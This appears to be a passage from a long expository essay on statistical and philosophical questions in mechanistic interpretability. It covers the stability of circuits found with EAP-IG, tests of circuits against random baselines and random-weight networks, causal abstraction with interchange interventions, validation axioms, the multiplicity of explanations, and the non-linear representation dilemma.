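Finding a circuit involves estimating many average effects, one for each connection. By one count, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections. Measuring the exact effect of each on 1,000 prompts, with two runs per measurement, would take about 65 million runs, so most researchers approximate the effects.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates how much patching a connection would change the output. It multiplies the change in the connection's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with that activation. This works well only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the activation changes. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) instead averages the gradient at several points between the clean and corrupted inputs. The software then averages each connection's score over all the prompts and selects the highest-scoring connections for the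 circuit.

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tested how stable the resulting circuits are in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2, a newer model with about a billion parameters. The tasks were the names task, subject-verb agreement, and completing sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. For each combination of model and task, the researchers made 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and ran EAP-IG on each. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. For example, two circuits of ten connections each that share seven have an overlap of 7/13, or 0.54.

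The average overlap was 0.56 with bootstrap samples and 0.79 in a second experiment that used newly generated datasets. Some of the results are below, where "error" is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model gave different answers.

| Model and task | Error, bootstrap | Overlap, bootstrap | Error, new data | Overlap, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 11% | 0.67 | 3% | 0.88 |
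| GPT-2 small, verbs | 8% | 1.00 | 6% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2, names | 66% | 0.39 | 15% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.2, verbs | 80% | 0.66 | 77% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.2 (instruction-tuned), years | 21% | 0.33 | 18% | 0.51 |

Bootstrapping is supposed to imitate drawing new data, so it is odd that it made circuits less stable than new data did. For Llama 3.2 on names, the error also fell from 66% to 15%, which is far too much for resampling to explain. Something else probably differed between the two experiments, so the effect of sampling may be smaller than 0.56 suggests.

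Many of the Llama circuits were also poor descriptions of the model. The lowest overlap the paper highlights, 0.071, came from changing the approximation method for the instruction-tuned model on the task with names. One circuit had nine connections and the other had six, and they shared only one. But these circuits' answers differed from the model's on at least 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is not surprising. The circuits in the last row of the table are more worrying, because they gave the model's answer on about four prompts in five and still had little in common.

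The paper also varied several choices at once for GPT-2 small on the task with years, which produced 330 circuits. All of them left out the same 99% or so of the model's 32,491 connections. Of the 464 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only a handful appeared in more than 80% of them, so the circuits had little in common beyond a very small core. The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples.

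Some of this instability comes from the approximation and some from having too little data. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a variant of EAP-IG that weights each gradient by how far the activation moves at that step. Across different samples of 1,000 prompts, its circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) found that circuits in image models became steadily more stable as the researchers used more images, as expected if the instability came from sampling error. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 repeated runs of its method, which is designed for stability. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy, though, since a method that always selected the first hundred connections would be perfectly stable but useless for explaining the model.

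Other disagreements would remain even with unlimited data. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that a circuit's score depends heavily on how researchers ablate everything outside it. In the task with names, zero ablation also removes anything that makes the model produce a name at all, whereas mean ablation tests only how the model picks the right one. Both tests can be exact and still give different scores because they measure different things.

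A score can also vary greatly for purely arithmetical reasons. A common measure divides a circuit's effect by the full model's effect, so the ideal value is 1. If the model's effect on some prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the score is 21, even though the two effects differ by only 0.2. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* found that most extremely bad scores on single prompts arose this way, and concluded that such variation is largely harmless.

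### Testing circuits against random ones

A high score means little without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied statistical tests to six published circuits. Two came from networks compiled from short programs, and researchers had found the other four in trained models. Three strict tests describe an ideal circuit:

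- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the model as the other way round. (The test allowed anything from 40% to 60%.)
- Independence: with the circuit knocked out, how well the rest of the network does on a prompt should be unrelated to how well the full model does.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing one that the researchers had added at random.

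The compiled circuits passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing descriptions of computer code passed only minimality. The circuits for names and years failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the circuit for names, and about half from the one for years, without making them noticeably less faithful to the model.

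In the first two tests, a pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a circuit passes if the data don't show a difference from the ideal. This is more likely when there are few prompts. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

They also compared each circuit with 100 random ones. By their chosen standard, a circuit passed if it was more faithful to the model than at least 96 of the random ones. The circuits for names and years passed even when the random circuits were 90% of the size of the whole model. But even a random circuit that large is likely to lack something essential, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. If a task needs 20 particular connections and a random circuit includes each with 90% probability, it has all 20 only 12% of the time.

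Statistics play a different role here than in a drug trial. Researchers sample random circuits because there are too many to test them all. If they could test every circuit, they would know exactly where the published one ranks.

Beating random circuits also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the damage from ablating a task's own circuit with the damage from ablating the circuits for five other tasks. The damage was usually similar for circuits built from components larger than neurons. In some models, the circuits for names and for Boolean logic were identical. Circuits built from single neurons overlapped much less.

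Patching experiments can include controls of this kind from the start. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patched heads with activations from a matching prompt, and counted an effect only if it was larger than in two controls. The first control used the same heads, but with activations from a prompt that followed the same rule with different words. The second used the same number of heads, chosen at random from outside the circuit.

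### Networks with random weights

Averages from patching can show false effects when many components are tested without correcting for the number of tests. If none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any average effect on a task, testing each at the usual 5% level would still make about seven appear to matter. The same problem arose in 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested a great many spots in its brain without correction and found some whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

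*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends a control that catches more than this error, which is to run the same analysis on networks with random weights. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had already proposed such a test for methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relies on. If the analysis gives a score at least as high as the real one on k out of B random networks, the p-value is

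p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.01.

The paper applied this test to probes of BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes of every layer could tell positive film reviews from negative ones much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes of 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only probes of the middle layers did significantly better than those of the random networks. The comparison measures what training has added, so a layer that does no better than the random networks may still contain the information. A word like "terrible" reveals a reviewer's opinion before the network processes it, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers.

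Some methods pass this kind of test. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for 175 known features in each of three language models. When it repeated the search with random weights, it found none of the features in two of the models and 11 in the third. It used only one random version of each model, which is too few for the formula above, but the difference from the trained models was large.

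A random-network control has a different meaning for ablation. It can show that a result has been misinterpreted, but it does not cast doubt on the effect itself. Ablating a head in a random network can change that network's output. That change is a real effect, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that the head carries out a task the network learned.

### Which claims need statistical inference

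One patched run is enough to show, without statistics, that a head made a difference to one answer and that it *can* make a difference to answers of that kind. One exception is also enough to refute a claim about every prompt without statistics, but no sample can prove such a claim. If 300 random prompts contain no exception, exceptions could still make up about 1% of all prompts.

Researchers need statistical inference to estimate an average effect only when there are too many prompts to run. Someone who defines a task as completing "The war lasted from the year 17YY to the year 17" for every YY from 02 to 98 can run all 97 prompts and get an exact average. But most tasks that people care about are open-ended, and Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching supports no claims about prompts unlike the ones in the experiment. A larger sample from the same template gives a more precise estimate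 of the average for that template but no evidence about other phrasings.

The claim that something makes *no* difference across a task needs particular care, because a small experiment may have missed the effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore calculate how large an effect they could have detected. Their test had an 80% chance of detecting an accuracy advantage of between 0.013 and 0.026, depending on the model, for circuits tested on tokens as common as those used to find them. They can rule out a large advantage with some confidence, but not a tiny one.

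Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish exploratory patching, which looks for components that might matter, from confirmatory patching, which checks a proposed circuit. Exploration may need only a few similar prompts. But researchers who select the components with the largest effects will tend to select some whose effects happened to be unusually large on those prompts. Measuring the effects again on new prompts corrects for this, and is easier than recruiting new patients for a second trial.

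## How far ablation and patching results are evidence of a mechanism

A patching experiment can be either an association study or a mechanistic study, in Shan and Williamson's terms, depending on the causal question. Suppose the question is whether repeating a name affects which name GPT-2 small predicts. Recording the model's answers to many prompts with and without the repetition is an association study, because it measures the putative cause and effect together. Patching a head that may lie between the prompt and the answer is a mechanistic study of the same question. But if the question is whether that head affects the answer, the same patching experiment is an association study. A mechanistic study would then have to examine what happens between the head and the output, as path patching does.

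Zero ablation is weaker evidence about the first question than patching is. An activation copied from another prompt is the head's actual response to that prompt, so patching tests two links together, from prompt to head and from head to answer. Zero ablation tests only the second. If a neuron's activation is 10 on every prompt and later layers need it, ablating the neuron would ruin the answers, but it can't be a step by which the prompt affects them, because the prompt doesn't affect the neuron. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) draw much the same distinction in *Causal Abstraction*. They treat a test that only varies the input as a chain of two variables, and mediation as a chain of three, from input to component to output. For ablation, they instead treat the input and the component as two separate causes of the output.

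In a two-page note, *Evidential Pluralism and Explainable AI*, Williamson (2021) connected Evidential Pluralism with explainable AI. The theory requires a mechanism only *normally*, and exceptions seem likely in neural networks. The researcher chooses the prompts, so no confounder can influence both the prompt and the answer. If the model's answer switches from "Mary" to "John" when one word of the prompt changes, that change made the difference, whatever happened inside the model.

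It is harder to know which aspect of the change mattered. Replacing the second "John" with "Anna" removes a repetition but also adds a third name. Patching or better-chosen prompts may help to separate the two.

Evidence of a mechanism is more useful for prompts that nobody has tried. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this, but that anyone who knows that some of CLIP's neurons respond to both images and writing could easily predict it. A test with labelled apples would also have revealed the problem, but someone would have had to think of it.

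### Finding a part and explaining what it does

A high patching score shows that a component matters, but on Illari and Williamson's definition, a mechanism also includes what the parts do and how they are organised. A car won't start without its battery or without fuel, so ablation would give both the same score, although they do different jobs.

Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* applies the philosophy of mechanisms to explainable AI (XAI) and describes localisation as one stage of a longer process. Researchers first break a behaviour down into simpler operations (decomposition), then find the part that performs each operation (localisation). They may then put the pieces back together in a working model (recomposition). Patching helps mainly with localisation, and even there it isn't enough on its own, because a patching score doesn't show which operation the part performs.

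Rabiza, and Kästner and Crook, both illustrate the whole process with the work of Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others on InceptionV1. Some neurons in this image-classifying network seemed to detect curves. The researchers generated images that activated each neuron as strongly as possible, and sorted the neurons of the first five layers into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections back from the curve detectors towards the input. Early neurons respond to simple stripes, later ones combine these into lines and slight curves, and the curve detectors combine those.

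Another explanation was that the neurons recognised a few particular curved objects rather than curves in general. To rule this out, the researchers tested the neurons on artificial curves and found that they responded regardless of colour or whether the shape was filled in. Finally, they built their own curve detector by setting all the weights (the strengths of the connections) by hand according to their account. It responded to images much as InceptionV1 did.

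Kästner and Crook regard the hand-built network as a severe test, which the account would probably have failed if it were false. The network shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves. It doesn't by itself show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm, since a different design might respond in the same way. InceptionV1's weights, which the researchers had already examined, are stronger evidence that it does.

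Each of those weights shows by itself what depends on what, unlike the position of the string in Cartwright's pencil sharpener. A weight of 0.5 between two neurons means that raising the first neuron's activation by 1 raises the input to the second by 0.5, if nothing else changes. To describe how a network's parts are connected is therefore already to describe difference-making. So the critics' claim that evidence of a mechanism is always evidence of difference-making fits networks better than it fits pencil sharpeners or sand filters.

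Kästner and Crook conclude that researchers should study complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by combining many methods in one coordinated investigation. They contrast this with the common practice of matching a single explanation method to each situation. The comparison with biology is good in that nobody designed the curve detectors, which emerged in training and which researchers had to discover.

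### When every part is already known

The comparison does not extend to what researchers have to discover. Lind could not have known about vitamin C, and much of cell biology consists of finding molecules that nobody knew existed. Geiger and colleagues remark that researchers studying a network have the lowest-level causal details from the start. Anyone with the weights can calculate what every neuron will do on any input and after any intervention.

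This makes it trivial to show that *some* mechanism links a prompt to an answer. The full calculation is a mechanism, and researchers have a complete account of it before they patch anything. But it consists of millions or billions of multiplications, and nobody can learn much by reading through them. Researchers want a simpler description that is still true of the network, so they need a way to tell whether a simple algorithm describes the calculation or is merely plausible.

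Causal abstraction is the most developed answer. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

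1. Let B₁ be 1 if the first pair matches and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Let B₂ be 1 if the second pair matches and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Answer "yes" if B₁ = B₂.

Now take a small network for the same task, a simplified version of one that Geiger and colleagues describe. Each object is coded as 0 or 1, so the input is four numbers, x₁ to x₄. The first layer has four neurons:

p = max(0, x₁ − x₂), q = max(0, x₂ − x₁), r = max(0, x₃ − x₄), s = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

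The sum p + q is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and r + s works the same way for the second pair. The later layers calculate the absolute difference between these sums, and the network outputs "yes" if the result is 0.

The neurons r and s together correspond to B₂, though no single neuron does. We can test this with an interchange intervention. In the input 1, 1, 1, 0, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". In a second input, 0, 0, 1, 1, both pairs match. If we run the algorithm on the first input but give B₂ the value it has on the second, the answer changes to "yes". If we run the network on the first input but copy in the values of r and s from the second, which are both 0, the network also outputs "yes".

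An interchange intervention on a network is activation patching in which the algorithm predicts what each patch should do. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of input pairs for which the patched network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. For r and s together, it is 100%. If someone thought that s alone corresponded to B₂, they would copy only s. In the example, that would leave r at 1, and the network would still answer "no". The patched network would agree with the algorithm on 168 of the 256 possible input pairs, or 66%, which is only modestly above the 50% that patching nothing would give.

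This is better evidence of what a component does than an ordinary patching score, which would show only that r and s matter. The interchange interventions also show that the rest of the network uses nothing from them except whether the pair matches. Replacing a second pair of 0, 1 with 1, 0 changes both neurons but, as the algorithm predicts, never changes the answer.

The general definition requires more than matching answers. Let L be the network and H the algorithm, let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

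τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words, we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and translate its final state, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this equation alone doesn't settle where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. For that, one must also assign each variable its own separate group of low-level variables, as B₂ has r and s.

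In trained networks, it is often hard to find a separate group of neurons for each variable because the same neurons carry several variables at once. For example, two neurons might carry one variable in their sum and another in their difference. If their activations are 3 and 1 on one input and 5 and 5 on another, setting them to 6 and 4 patches in the second input's sum while keeping the first input's difference. This amounts to rotating the axes used to describe the activations and patching along one of the new axes. Geiger and colleagues report that, in a network trained on the puzzle with the two pairs, earlier researchers could not match the algorithm to groups of neurons directly, but that they themselves could after a rotation. They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the rotation until patching produces the answers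 that the algorithm predicts.

### Checking every step

Matching answers may not be enough if the intermediate steps don't match. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, object that interchange intervention accuracy doesn't directly test whether a network's internal states correspond to those of the algorithm. They propose axioms that do. The researcher divides the network and the algorithm into the same number of steps, and supplies one function that reads the algorithm's variables off the network's activations and another that turns values of those variables back into activations. Four conditions must then hold on nearly all inputs:

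- Prefix equivalence: if both start from the same input, the variables read off the network after each step are the ones that the algorithm has calculated.
- Component equivalence: if a single step of the algorithm starts from what the network had calculated just before, its result matches the network's.
- Prefix replaceability: if the algorithm does the first few steps and the network does the rest, the final answer doesn't change.
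- Component replaceability: if the algorithm does any single step and the network does all the others, the final answer doesn't change.

The conditions on prefixes are there because small errors accumulate, as they do in a chain of medical evidence. An interpretation could therefore pass every test of its components and still be a poor account of the whole.

Researchers can check the axioms by counting how many test inputs violate each one. Palumbo and colleagues did this for a small transformer they had trained to decide whether a logical formula with five variables and ten clauses could be true. They concluded that the first part of the network reads the clauses and the second checks the formula against different assignments of true and false to the variables (32 are possible). They report that this interpretation satisfies the axioms, which they consider necessary, though perhaps not always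 sufficient.

The first two conditions require only reading the activations, while the last two require interventions. Neither observation nor intervention is enough by itself. A network may contain information that it doesn't use, as probes have shown, and it can give the right answer after an intervention without having gone through the steps that the algorithm describes. The need for both resembles the Russo-Williamson thesis, except that here both provide evidence about the mechanism.

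### More than one explanation

Even strict tests may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every candidate explanation. They tried two ways of explaining a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that calculated XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

The first approach was to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all.

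The second was to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 mappings onto the neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including mappings for both algorithms.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but still left more than one. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

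Some of this variety is less troubling than the numbers make it look. If a neuron does nothing useful, adding it to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Two circuits can also both be real. A person can live with either kidney alone, but that doesn't make "the left kidney filters the blood" and "the right kidney filters the blood" rival theories.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how more interventions can settle such a case. Two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. The circuit with only A, the one with only B and the one with both all reproduce the network's behaviour. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because two are equally small. But if we set B to 1 when the input is 0, the network's output changes to 1, whereas the circuit with only A still gives 0. The same test on A rules out the circuit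 with only B, which leaves the correct circuit, the one with both.

This remedy doesn't rule out the 159 mappings, because they had already passed intervention tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we might accept several explanations if each is good enough for predicting or controlling the network. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make identical predictions. The comparison applies only to explanations that make the same predictions for every possible test. Two algorithms that both compute XOR may imply different results for some further intervention, and then it makes sense to try that intervention.

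It is less clear how serious the problem is in language models. The circuits that Bayat Makou and colleagues found were different but largely interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the researcher's choices of method instead of the input, and found that different, equally defensible choices led to circuits that were not interchangeable. That is worse for anyone who wants to rely on a circuit, because the choice of method then determines which explanation they get.

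*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. Researchers usually study prompts on which the model does well, so they may have been working where the problem of alternative circuits is mildest.

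### Maps that fit anything

Rotations give the researcher some freedom in how to match an algorithm to a network, but there can be too much freedom. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between activations and variables can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it.

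Two of the assumptions do most of the work. One is that no two inputs produce exactly the same activations in any layer. The activations then identify the input, as a fingerprint identifies a person. A complicated enough map can recover the input from them and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable would have. The other assumption is that for every possible answer, each layer has some activations that lead to it. After an interchange intervention, the map can therefore supply activations that produce whatever answer the algorithm predicts. (The remaining assumptions are that the possible inputs form a countable set, that the network is big enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and that it solves the task.)

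The theorem shows only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to find such maps by training. On the puzzle with the two pairs, their most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of over 80% for a small, untrained network with random weights. They then tested language models on a version of the names task, using an algorithm with one intermediate variable, the order of the names. Accuracy was nearly perfect for models with random weights.

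One of these models, with 410 million parameters, began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most complex map gave near-perfect accuracy at every stage, even before training. With rotations, accuracy was near-perfect only in the fully trained model, and at earlier stages it roughly followed the model's own performance.

So a high accuracy may be due more to the map than to the network. This is the old problem with probes, which can learn a task themselves instead of detecting what the network has learned. As with probes, running the same search on a random network is a good check.

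The theorem resembles an argument that Hilary Putnam and John Searle made decades ago. They argued that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation, because one can always match its states to the steps of a program. A common reply was that the match must preserve causes and effects as well as the sequence of states. Causal abstraction meets this requirement, but the same problem still arises.

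Geiger and colleagues accept the result. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, since the map allows someone to control the network as the algorithm describes. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. For example, a device might work out whether the first pair matches and, separately, calculate the final answer from all four objects at once. It never compares the second pair alone, but we can recover that comparison, because the second pair matches exactly when the device's two results are both "yes" or both "no". With this translation, the device implements the three-step algorithm.

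They object that such an explanation gives little help in predicting anything new. Suppose a child has done the puzzle with shapes and faces and then sees shapes and arrows. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, we should expect success as soon as the child can tell up from down. The algorithm supports that prediction only if the child can compare arrows in the same way as faces. An artificial translation that happens to work for faces gives no reason to expect that the child can.

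One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this reply. They tested a complex map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, and its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned something about particular names, not how the model handles names in general. But the reply has a limit, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names. How demanding a test of generalisation is depends on how much the new inputs differ from the old ones.

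The other response is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. That rules out the worst cases, but it assumes that networks store variables in a simple way, and they don't always. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, whose codes no linear map could untangle. Simple maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear maps more flexible than rotations can combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one of its tests, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

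### Causes or calculations

Treating ablation and patching results as evidence of a mechanism assumes that a network has causes and effects in it. Buijsman (2026) argues in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics* that, strictly speaking, it doesn't, because a trained model is a mathematical function that can run on many computers, and the causal processes take place in the chips. On this view, a wrong answer caused by a faulty chip is a fact about the chip, not the model.

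Buijsman still thinks we can ask what the output would have been if some part of the model had been different, and restates Woodward's conditions for an intervention without the word "cause". A researcher who overwrites an activation can satisfy all of them. The new value replaces the one the model would have calculated, and it affects the output only through the part of the calculation that uses it.

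The hard part is explaining why dependence runs in only one direction. We explain a model's output by its input and not the other way round, but equations have no direction, and some programs work backwards from a desired output to the smallest input change that would produce it. Buijsman's solution is that a program has an order of execution, and whenever it runs, the earlier values determine the later ones.

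One could reply that researchers only patch models running on real machines, where overwriting a number is as physical as clamping an artery. Their results would be the same on either view. But Buijsman's view matters for the dispute about whether activities, such as an enzyme cutting a molecule, are more than difference-making, because it is hard to see what the corresponding activity would be when one number is the sum of two others. Buijsman suggests that a mechanistic account of a model could describe operations instead, and adds that if operations are just difference-makers, this account differs little from Woodward's.

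Even on this view, knowing that a head matters is different from knowing what it does. Patching showed that the Name Movers in GPT-2 small affect the answer, but Wang and colleagues needed a separate calculation to learn that these heads copy names. They could not have learned this from the patching scores, whether we call the calculation causal or mathematical.
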